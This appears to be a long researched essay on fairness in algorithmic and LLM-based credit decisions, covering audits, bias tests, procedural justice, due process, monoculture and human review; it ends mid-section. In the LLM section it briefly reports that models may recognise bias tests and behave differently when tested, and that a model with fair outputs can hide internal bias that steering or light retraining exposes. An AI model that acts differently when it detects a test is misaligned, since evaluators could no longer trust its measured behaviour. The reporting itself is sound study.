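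The profit test covers only people who got loans, so a lender that refused minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly would pass. Estimating race from names adds error, which Coots and colleagues note may make racial gaps look smaller than they are. The audit covers only one platform, although they cite studies of credit scores that found similar miscalibration for Black borrowers and for women.

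### Earlier evidence from mortgages

Research on mortgages had mostly found disadvantages for minority borrowers. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, summarise two influential studies from 2022. In one, Fuster and colleagues found that replacing a traditional mortgage model with machine learning increased the differences in credit outcomes between racial groups. This happened mainly because the flexible model found more patterns in the data, not because it had access to anything resembling race. The change also improved predictions and expanded credit overall, according to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026).

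The other study, by Robert Bartlett (who also worked on the fintech audit) and colleagues, used the pricing rules for government-backed mortgages to separate the effect of race from that of credit risk. Lenders that used algorithms charged Black and Latino borrowers higher rates than comparable borrowers, but the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders. In the fintech audit, by contrast, Black borrowers got relatively cheap loans. The two studies covered different products and used different tests, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that automation can leave prices too high or too low for the risk.

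Approvals show a similar mixture. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical White applicants, even within the same bank and with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. However, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that recorded risk factors, such as lower credit scores and higher borrowing relative to the home's value, explain most of the raw difference in refusals. A lender could therefore treat applicants with identical files the same way and still approve the groups at very different rates.

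### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that cannot use race in its model can still build several models that ignore race and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups. This idea comes from disparate-impact cases, in which a refused applicant first shows that the lender approves one group less often. The lender then argues that it needs its model to predict defaults. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the lender's purpose equally well with a smaller gap.

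Such alternatives often exist because many models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as which past borrowers are in the sample, and a different choice may change who gets a loan.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple way to exploit it. They trained thousands of versions of each kind of model on random resamples of the same data. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and tested it on new data. When the models predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year, the search reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.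 The random forest's predictions also improved slightly, but those of logistic regression got slightly worse. On a smaller dataset of German credit applicants, where the gap was already small, the search made no reliable difference.

If two groups default at different rates, a perfect model has to approve them at different rates. Laufer and colleagues proved that this limit applies only above a certain level of accuracy, and in their data real models fell well short of that level. Below it, some rule exists that is just as good for the lender and approves both groups at the same rate, though the lender may be unable to find it with the data it has.

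A lender might also object that finding the least discriminatory model is too hard. The problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. A firm with complete information about its applicants could still get very close to the best answer efficiently, but real firms have only samples, so how close they can get depends on their data.

After a lender has made its decisions, an applicant's lawyers can almost always construct a rule that would have been perfectly accurate on the lender's old data and had no gap among its recent applicants. Such a rule could simply memorise past cases, which would make it useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should consider how an alternative is likely to perform in future. Because results on past data may not hold for new applicants, a lender that searches in good faith may also reject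 the model that later turns out to be the fairest. With the resampled random forests, the search picked the version with the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about American lenders' practices. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. Staff review each variable before it enters a model, and some institutions keep a red list of forbidden variables, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those clearly connected to repaying debt. Models that approve or price loans get the closest scrutiny, including tests for disparate impact.

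Lenders vary widely in how they test their models and look for alternatives. They do this work mainly because government examiners inspect it, and those examiners may visit even if no customer has complained. Companies that sell credit scores are outside these rules, so a lender may have to test a score it did not design.

A less discriminatory model is usually one with a smaller gap in approval rates between groups. Choosing such a model gives priority to that measure. This choice does not ensure that the model is calibrated for each group, and it would not necessarily have corrected the prices that women paid on the fintech platform.

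### Language models as credit screeners

The models above calculate risk from a fixed list of variables. Researchers have also asked large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, to decide on loan applications. Lenders do not normally let a language model make credit decisions alone, but they are adding these models to customer service and other parts of their business where similar biases could matter.

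Ordinary credit models still predict default better than large language models do from tables of financial data. Datta and Prahallad (*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the records of 2,000 credit-card customers and twelve worked examples. It ranked defaulters as riskier than other customers 72% of the time, compared with 79% for a random forest. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tested three small open models without worked examples. They scored 61% to 67% on the same measure, compared with 73% for a conventional model.

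Claude caught 47% of the defaulters, while the random forest caught 37%. But the published figures imply that Claude also flagged about 12% of the good customers, compared with about 5% for the random forest. If a lender used these predictions to refuse people, choosing Claude over the random forest would more than double the wrongful refusals. Including the random forest's prediction in the prompt raised Claude's ranking score to 78%, but adding Claude's output to the random forest did not help.

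Early tests for racial bias found large gaps. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications and created six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and charging them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low scores. Eight models from three companies showed similar patterns. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also found gaps in several open models, and these were larger than the racial gaps in historical lending data.

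Bowen and colleagues also compared the recommendations with how real loans turned out. Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates. After accounting for credit risk, the researchers found that GPT-4 Turbo recommended similar interest rates for both groups when it was not given their race, but higher rates for Black borrowers when it was. By the logic of the profit test, the higher rates had no business justification.

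The size of the gap depended heavily on the prompt. Telling the model to use no bias eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by 60%. Replacing the stated race with a name that most people associate with Black or white Americans reduced the gaps to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates, according to slides on the same project by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) used loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States and found that the way they turned a table into text also changed both accuracy and fairness. Some formats improved the predictions but widened the gaps between groups.

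More recent models show smaller gaps, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The applicants had identical finances, but the prompt stated their race, gender, age, citizenship and education. On average, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than White applicants, women 0.53 points higher than men, and people with degrees 1.54 points higher than people without. Not every model followed this pattern, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower than White applicants. A one-point gap would change the outcome only for applicants very close to a cut-off.

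Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering lending, hiring and medical triage. They indicated race and gender only through names. They found no statistically reliable difference between groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. In lending, however, the test could have missed small differences in how the models ranked applicants. The order in which applications were listed mattered about as much as any demographic difference. In a ranking of four candidates, the one listed first gained about 0.11 places.

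These results do not prove that newer models are fairer, because the tests also used different prompts and signals of race. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked the models what the request was for. The models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, which is closer to what a lender would send.

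It may be easy to make a model discriminate even if it passes such a test. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, treated both equally. But its internal calculations distinguished between them, and strengthening that difference at certain points reversed almost all its decisions. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of its numerical settings made it consistently biased. A lender that adapts a model or rewrites its instructions would therefore need to repeat the test.

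### Groups and individuals

All of these tests compare groups, but group averages can look fair while individual decisions are arbitrary. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this with financial complaints from American customers. Language models rewrote each complaint in styles typical of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. The share of complaints awarded money differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

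Some rewrites changed relevant facts, but decisions also varied among the rewrites that two independent checkers had passed. Priest then had GPT-4o-mini, one of the three systems, rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before deciding. This removed 94% of its gap by education and 87% by social class, but did not make its decisions on individual complaints more consistent.

The example of the two groups shows why parity cannot guarantee proper treatment. The lender wrongly refused 60 good borrowers in group A. If it had approved them and refused 60 other good borrowers from the same group, its approval rate, error rates and PPV would all be the same. These measures depend on how many mistakes the lender makes, not on who suffers them or why. A lender could even refuse 12% of each group by lottery, without considering any applicant, and the two groups would still have equal approval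 rates and equal error rates of both kinds.

Narayanan makes a broader version of this objection. Comparing groups shows whether an institution treats some people worse than others, but not whether it gives anyone what it owes them. He gives the example of hiring software, whose makers advertise that it has passed bias audits without allowing independent tests of whether it can predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could rate men and women equally and still be worthless. (What a firm owes each person is a separate question about the process.)

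Defenders of automation reply that bias in software is easier to find and fix than bias in a loan officer. Vohra and Ravikiran could send software the same application repeatedly, changing only the name. This would not work with a loan officer, who would notice the repetition and whose records may contain too few similar cases to reveal a pattern. Narayanan accepts that bias is relatively easy to measure in a centralised automated system. He also gives examples of organisations that acted on it. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

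This is an advantage only if someone with access to the data looks for the bias and has the power to correct it. The fintech audit was possible because the platform handed over its loan records, but it withheld its risk score. Public scrutiny, lawsuits or the threat of them prompted the corrections that Narayanan describes. He adds that firms have been much more willing to fix statistical gaps than to offer explanations and appeals, which require the staff time that automation was meant to save.

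## What does a just process owe the person decided about?

A lender could treat every group alike and still refuse people without giving a reason or listening to a reply. Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is reached, rather than of its result. People care about it partly because a good process produces better decisions. For example, an applicant who can point out that a debt in her file belongs to someone else saves the lender from a mistake. Many people also believe that a decision-maker owes them certain treatment whatever the result.

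Suppose two lenders refuse the same people, and every refusal is correct. One hears each applicant before deciding, while the other refuses them within seconds and answers no questions. Anyone who thinks the second lender has wronged its applicants values process for its own sake, since a hearing would not have changed any decision.

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), quotes the US Supreme Court's statement that legal process in fact-finding serves to reduce the risk of wrong decisions. He also quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who held that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so denies their self-worth. A machine that was accurate enough could satisfy the Court's concern but not Mashaw's.

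### What a fair process contains

A fair decision rests on relevant reasons. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, imagine a coach who picks a running team by the colour of people's shoes. The coach may apply this rule consistently and still have no good reason for it. Models have an advantage here, because their builders can check whether each characteristic helps predict loan repayment, while a loan officer may rely on a hunch.

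A characteristic can predict an outcome without being a good reason for a decision. Suppose the only shoe shop sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with large feet are faster. Shoe colour then predicts speed until the shop changes its stock. Other facts predict well but seem unfair to use. Many American states limit how far car insurers may count events such as the death of a spouse or child against a customer, even if such events make a claim more likely. People have to decide which predictive facts a firm may use, whether software or staff apply the rule.

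Fixed scoring models are clearly more consistent than people. In 2005, the Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines that had bound them. Huq reports that differences between judges then rose sharply and almost doubled in some places. Consistency also helps people plan, since an applicant who knows the rule can work towards meeting it. Language models are a partial exception, because rewording a complaint sometimes changed their decision.

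People are better than automated systems at considering information that nobody expected. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official looked into it. Unlike a form with fixed fields, a language model can process an unexpected explanation, but its developers would still have to show that it gives the explanation proper weight.

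Correcting a mistake requires access to the evidence and the power to change the outcome. A member of staff can correct the decision about one applicant, while an engineer who repairs a model can help everyone the fault affected. A model does neither on its own, nor does a call-centre employee who can only relay the refusal.

Finally, somebody must answer for the decision, and software cannot. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) argues that people should often have to give the reasons and respond to applicants' arguments themselves, because chatbots can now simulate reasoning. A chatbot can write a plausible justification that played no part in the decision. However, a person can answer for a model without deciding every case, provided they know how it works and can change or stop it.

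Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain why being able to challenge a decision matters even though nobody reviews most decisions. They argue that a system is legitimate if people have rational grounds for trusting it and a real ability to act on their distrust. A published accuracy test may give people grounds for trust, but an applicant who doubts her own result also needs someone she can appeal to.

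### When is automation legitimate at all?

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue for asking whether a practice is legitimate before asking whether it is fair between groups. If a firm should not be using software to make a certain kind of decision, equalising the software's error rates across groups does not help and may make the practice look respectable. They do not reject all automation. Banks, for example, use models to spot stolen credit cards, and customers have little at stake because American law caps their liability at $50 under certain conditions.

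For consequential decisions, they want the firm to justify its system by explaining how the predicted outcome relates to goals that everyone affected can agree on, showing that the system is accurate in practice, and giving people a way to seek a different result.

Agreed goals are hard to find in lending because the lender wants profit and the applicant wants cheap credit. Both can probably accept that a lender should avoid loans that people will not repay. A customer has much less reason to accept the revenue scores that some banks use to raise rates. A requirement that both sides accept the goal would therefore allow default prediction but count against revenue scores.

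Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also ask how accurate a system must be before a firm may use it, but give no figure. Their example is child protection, where a typical model ranks a high-risk case above a low-risk one 70% to 80% of the time. That may be better than the alternative, but it is little comfort to a family that loses a child because of a wrong prediction. The credit model researchers built for the fintech audit was slightly less accurate.

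No single threshold would make sense for all these decisions. A modest improvement over human judgment can justify using a model if somebody has to decide anyway, but not taking a drastic step based on a weak prediction when the decision-maker could wait, gather more evidence or do something milder.

### Does each person deserve individual judgment?

The computer scientist Reuben Binns defends individual justice, the principle that a decision-maker must assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. He argues that this needs human judgment because a statistical model can only generalise. Just Security also lists the right to have one's case addressed on its merits among the rights of people subject to public decisions.

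Drawing on the work of the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that even judgments that seem individual rely on generalisation. An insurer that fits a recording device in a customer's car can judge that driver's risk only by comparing the recordings with those of other drivers, some of whom had accidents. A loan officer who trusts an applicant because of her steady job is also generalising from earlier borrowers with steady jobs. People who complain about a lack of individual treatment are therefore often objecting that the decision-maker ignored a relevant fact.

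This reply works well for predictions but less well for accusations. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, infers from those odds that it is blue now. A friend who walks past thinks it is blue because it looks blue. Only the friend's evidence depends on what the screen shows, so if the screen turns out to have been another colour, the friend's eyesight or judgment must have failed, while the owner was merely unlucky.

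Huq concludes that statistical evidence can support predictions but is a poor basis for deterring or blaming people. People gain nothing by behaving well if an authority punishes them for resembling wrongdoers. The distinction applies to consumers too. A lender that refuses a loan because similar borrowers often default is predicting, whereas an insurer that rejects a claim as fraudulent is accusing the customer of lying and should need evidence about that claim.

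A more modest argument supports individual judgment in ordinary lending. Nobody can expect a lender to discover every relevant fact about an applicant, since this would be expensive and intrusive. But applicants often know what is unusual about their case and would gladly volunteer it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that refusing even to receive this information may fail a cost-benefit test, because applicants can provide it so easily.

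### Due process and the price of a safeguard

Much of the thinking about what people are entitled to comes from the law on how governments must treat them. The legal scholar Danielle Citron applied that law to software in 2008. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain, she was concerned with agencies that turn written rules into code. Programmers make mistakes, and when a rule is vague they have to choose a meaning. In choosing, they make policy without the authority to do so, and the people affected may never learn that anyone made a choice. Citron proposed, among other things, that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision so that people could challenge the decision.

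Safeguards cost money, however, and American courts decide how much process a government owes with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that it did not have to hold one beforehand, and weighed three things:

- The interest at stake: how much the person stands to lose.
- The risk of error: how likely the existing procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much a further safeguard would reduce that risk.
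- The government's interest, including the money and staff time that the further safeguard would take.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this weighing works, though courts do not reduce it to a sum. An agency stops the benefits of 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and each of those 100 suffers $3,000 of harm. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would cost $50 each. The reviewers would restore benefits to 40 of the 100, but would also mistakenly restore them to 20 of the other 900, at a cost of $1,500 each. Review would prevent $120,000 of harm, cause $30,000 of losses and cost $50,000 to run, so it would be worthwhile.

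Now suppose the agency was wrong about only 20 people. Equally skilled reviewers would restore benefits to 8 of them and mistakenly restore benefits to about 22 other people. This would prevent $24,000 of harm but cause $33,000 of losses, so review would do more harm than good even if it were free.

This is close to Huq's main argument against a general right to a human decision. If the machine is more accurate than the people who check it, their review may increase errors. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for safeguards that leave the people they are meant to protect worse off.

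Huq also rejects the view that dignity requires a human decision-maker, because an official who rushes a case or dislikes the person can be more degrading than an impersonal system. He does not think the demand for reasons settles the question either, because officials often act without giving any, and a model's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. He is writing about governments, and he excludes decisions that involve ethical judgment or for which there is too little data.

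Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, requiring that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He leaves open exactly what privacy, equality and due process would add. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) interprets his argument as a case for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

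In a shorter Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq argues that regular audits would enforce this right better than individual appeals. Wealthier and more confident people are more likely to appeal, even when the decision was right. If exam software favours rich schools, appeals may raise their pupils' grades further. An audit can cover everyone, including people who never complain.

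One of Huq's own examples is less favourable to machines. From 2013 to 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent without human involvement, and about 85% of those labels were wrong. When staff worked with the system, about 44% were wrong, although the two sets of claims may have differed in other ways. Huq understates the staff's accuracy by calling this not much better than flipping a coin. If one claim in 20 were fraudulent, someone who picked claims at random would be wrong 95% of the time. Huq's more basic question is whether the state had any affordable way to detect fraud reliably.

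His argument is strong against a rule that a person must reconsider every prediction. It is weaker against a right to correct the facts. An audit can find that a lender's model works well on average without discovering that one applicant's file contains someone else's debt. Correcting the file does not require anyone to overrule the model's judgment of risk. An employee can confirm that the debt is not hers, remove it and run the model again. This avoids most of the danger that human judgment will make the prediction worse. (Whether reviewers do make predictions worse is a question for experiments.)

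Mashaw instead criticized the *Mathews* test itself for treating accuracy as the only purpose of procedure, and so giving no weight to anything people are owed for its own sake. In the example of the two lenders, a hearing would fail the test because it would never change a result.

### When every firm uses the same model

A mistaken refusal does less damage if the applicant can go to another lender. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that one firm with a poor model does not necessarily wrong the good applicants it turns away. In their view, a lender that foolishly refuses reliable borrowers loses money, but it doesn't owe it to them to run its business well. Refusing people because of their race is wrong for other reasons. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan disagree because they think high stakes oblige even a single firm to have good reasons for its decisions.

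Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem arises when many firms use the same model, or train different models on the same data. A person whom the model misjudges may then be rejected by all of them, even if the model is highly accurate overall and treats groups equally. Researchers call this concentration algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes it as a severe bottleneck on opportunity and reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest American federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service.

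Suppose three lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would refuse only 0.8% of people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all used the same model, all three would refuse the same 20%. Each lender would still refuse the same number of people, but 25 times as many applicants would get no loan.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures monoculture's effect by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. In lending, a high ratio shows that refusals are concentrated on the same people, but not that those refusals are mistakes. Lenders with accurate but separate models would also tend to refuse the same people, because some applicants are very likely to default.

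The best evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real algorithmic decisions about the same applicants at several employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten. That figure alone shows little, because ten independent employers who each rejected about 72% of applicants would produce much the same result. But the pattern of rejections differed systematically from what independent decisions would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, the share rejected everywhere was very close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently.

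Monoculture can also hurt the firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any one of them would use alone. Firms that share an algorithm all overlook the same good applicants, some of whom might have been spotted by at least one firm if each had judged separately.

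*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion, and finds that arguments about people's control over their lives can count for or against it. A single standard may shut someone out everywhere, but an applicant who learns what to improve can also benefit everywhere. And if the shared model is much more accurate than those it replaces, fewer people may be wrongly refused.

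Creel has replied that people excluded by a shared system can reasonably reject it if an alternative that is easy to adopt would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it onto someone else. The alternative she prefers is for each firm to add some randomness.

Choosing between models at random is easier to justify when equally accurate models disagree about individual applicants, a situation called model multiplicity. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one wrongly refuses Ana and the other wrongly refuses Ben. If three lenders all use the first model, all three refuse Ana. If each lender independently picks one of the two models at random for each applicant, the chance that all three refuse Ana falls to one in eight, and Ben's chance is the same. The lenders lose no accuracy, but they give up some consistency, since Ana may get different answers from the same lender on different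 days.

Randomness would not help with an error in the credit file, however, because every model would use the same faulty data. Correcting the shared file may do more for people wrongly refused credit than varying the models.

### Should firms owe what governments owe?

Courts apply the *Mathews* test under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments but not private firms. A bank's duties to explain or correct its decisions come instead from specific statutes.

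Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain the usual reason for this difference. Governments have a monopoly over many important decisions, so a person they treat badly has nowhere else to go. A customer can leave a bad bank, and competition should in theory drive out firms that make foolish decisions. Firms also pass on their costs, so if they had to offer everyone a hearing, borrowers would pay higher rates and some small loans would disappear.

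The case for asking more of firms starts from their power over applicants. Losing access to credit or housing can matter as much as losing a public benefit. Applicants gain little by going elsewhere if other firms use the same model or the same faulty file. Competition also protects them poorly from occasional wrongful refusals, because these cost the lender little and it rarely discovers them.

Whether human review costs too much depends on how many applications are reviewed and how large the loans are. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and makes 600 loans. Having a person review every application at $40 each would add about $67 to the cost of each loan. Reviewing only the 80 refused applicants who dispute a fact would add about $5. Even $67 is small beside a $10,000 loan, but it would make a $200 loan far too expensive.

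A court that applies *Mathews* has to consider the person's interest as well as the government's budget, but a lender deciding how many staff to employ on disputes will naturally count its own costs and leave out much of the harm to applicants. This is a good reason for someone outside the firm to set minimum safeguards, though not for giving every borrower the equivalent of a court hearing. The case for requiring these safeguards is strongest for firms that dominate a market or supply the data and models that many others use.

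### What consumers think

Consumers are less hostile to automated decisions than the philosophical debate might suggest. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a survey of about 4,000 people by Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch. Each respondent considered a decision about a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described the cost, speed and accuracy of each, and let respondents switch.

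Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm, and 58.4% did so for the bank loan. When the algorithm offered a lower cost or a greater benefit, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the two were equal. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate one. When the algorithm was faster, 57% chose it, compared with 48% when the human was just as quick. Access to private information made no meaningful difference.

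Higher stakes made people more likely to want a human. For the traffic fine, 56% chose a human, while for the gift card, 56.4% chose the algorithm. The loan does not quite fit this pattern, because it matters more than a gift card, yet at least as large a share of people chose the algorithm for it.

Real applicants rarely get the information that these respondents had. When the survey included no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. People also tended to keep whichever decision-maker they had started with, so many customers will appear to prefer automation if a lender makes it the default. The survey also covered who should make the decision but not whether people would want to challenge a refusal. Someone might sensibly choose the algorithm for speed and still want a person to correct its mistakes.

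Other research gives mixed results. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, mostly from Western democracies. Fourteen compared human and algorithmic decisions. In one, 54% of respondents thought AI would make fairer decisions and 33% thought humans would. In several others, on subjects such as hiring and criminal justice, people rated human decisions as fairer, mainly because they believed algorithms ignore context.

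The kind of task seems to explain part of the disagreement. One study found that people considered algorithms fairer for simple decisions and humans fairer for complex ones, though they rated a combination of the two fairest for complex decisions. In another, human oversight made an algorithm seem fairer, but people still preferred a purely human decision. Two studies of loans found that people thought it fairest to divide money in proportion to applicants' repayment rates, which is closer to how a lender reasons than an equal split is.

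Starke and colleagues finished their search in March 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since.

Even current surveys could show only whether people feel fairly treated, not whether they are. Two studies in the review found that people judge an algorithm to be fairer when its decision favours them. An applicant may therefore judge a lending process by whether she got the loan rather than by how carefully it was carried out. Another study found that people were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes from an algorithm than from a human.

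Whether people feel heard still matters. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people who feel heard by officials are more likely to obey the law afterwards, although Huq notes that others have recently challenged this evidence. But people could also feel heard after a polite conversation with someone who has no power to change the decision. To know whether a lender treats people fairly, one would have to check how often valid objections change its decisions.

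In one experiment that Starke and colleagues describe, explaining an algorithm's results made it seem fairer when the explanation helped people see that everyone had benefited equally, but less fair when it helped them see that the results were uneven. A firm that cared only about seeming fair would therefore have reason to explain itself only when the explanation made it look good.

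## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers can overturn right decisions as well as wrong ones, so review reduces mistakes only if reviewers can tell the two apart well enough. Experiments and field studies suggest that this is often hard, and that it depends heavily on what reviewers know and how much time they have.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. The new error rate is:

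e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The first term counts the mistakes the reviewer misses, and the second counts the mistakes the reviewer adds. Review lowers the error rate only if the corrected mistakes, ec, outnumber the added ones, (1 − e)s. This gives the condition:

c/s > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions for each wrong one. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, that number is nine, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one.

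The table uses illustrative figures for a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones.

| | Reviewing every case | Reviewing disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong before review | 100 | 40 |
| Mistakes corrected | 40 | 16 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 45 | 3 |
| Wrong after review | 105 | 27 |

Review makes results worse in the first column and better in the second, although the reviewer is equally skilled in both. At these rates, review helps whenever more than about 11% of the decisions reviewed are wrong. The second column assumes that applicants mostly dispute decisions that are doubtful. If confident people dispute correct decisions just as readily, a smaller share of the disputed decisions will be wrong and review will help less.

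A reviewer who approves every decision changes nothing. One who reverses decisions at random is as likely to reverse a right decision as a wrong one, which helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time. It also becomes harder for a reviewer to reduce errors as models improve. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer reduces errors only by being more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

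These sums give every mistake equal weight. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than an unpaid loan could reasonably accept a few more mistakes overall if human review prevented enough wrongful refusals.

Improving on the machine is also only one possible standard for human review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Meeting the condition above shows only that they do better than the system alone.

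### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate work, each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate borrowing, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units. Applicants then chose how much to send back to the lender, and on average they sent back 108 units.

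The researchers used these results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 bank and personnel professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

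The professionals followed both systems equally, but neither very closely. Even when a system placed one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. The groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

Although the professionals ignored the advice too often to benefit from its accuracy, they still picked up its bias. When they decided alone, they favoured women over men. With the fair system this difference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. The generic system also biased their choices against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

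Before choosing, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices just as much with either system as with none. This eases the worry that biased people would use a fair system's grades to discriminate more precisely, but it also means that a fair system did not lead participants to rely less on their preferences.

In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

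The tasks were highly stylised. Returning a few euros in a game is not much like repaying a loan, and no real applicant's home or job was at stake. The fair model was also crude. It left out gender and nationality, but income or education can still reflect them. The researchers used this method because more sophisticated corrections had failed to protect both traits at once. They also measured the models' accuracy without a separate test group, so the reported accuracy may be too high.

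The professionals saw only the six traits that the generic model used, and could not phone an applicant or read a letter. The experiment is strong evidence that people are unlikely to remove bias by reviewing the same facts as the model, but it does not test what they can do with additional information.

### A gender-blind model and a biased reviewer

Lenders often remove protected traits from their models to prevent discrimination. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* why this may not work if a person makes the final decision.

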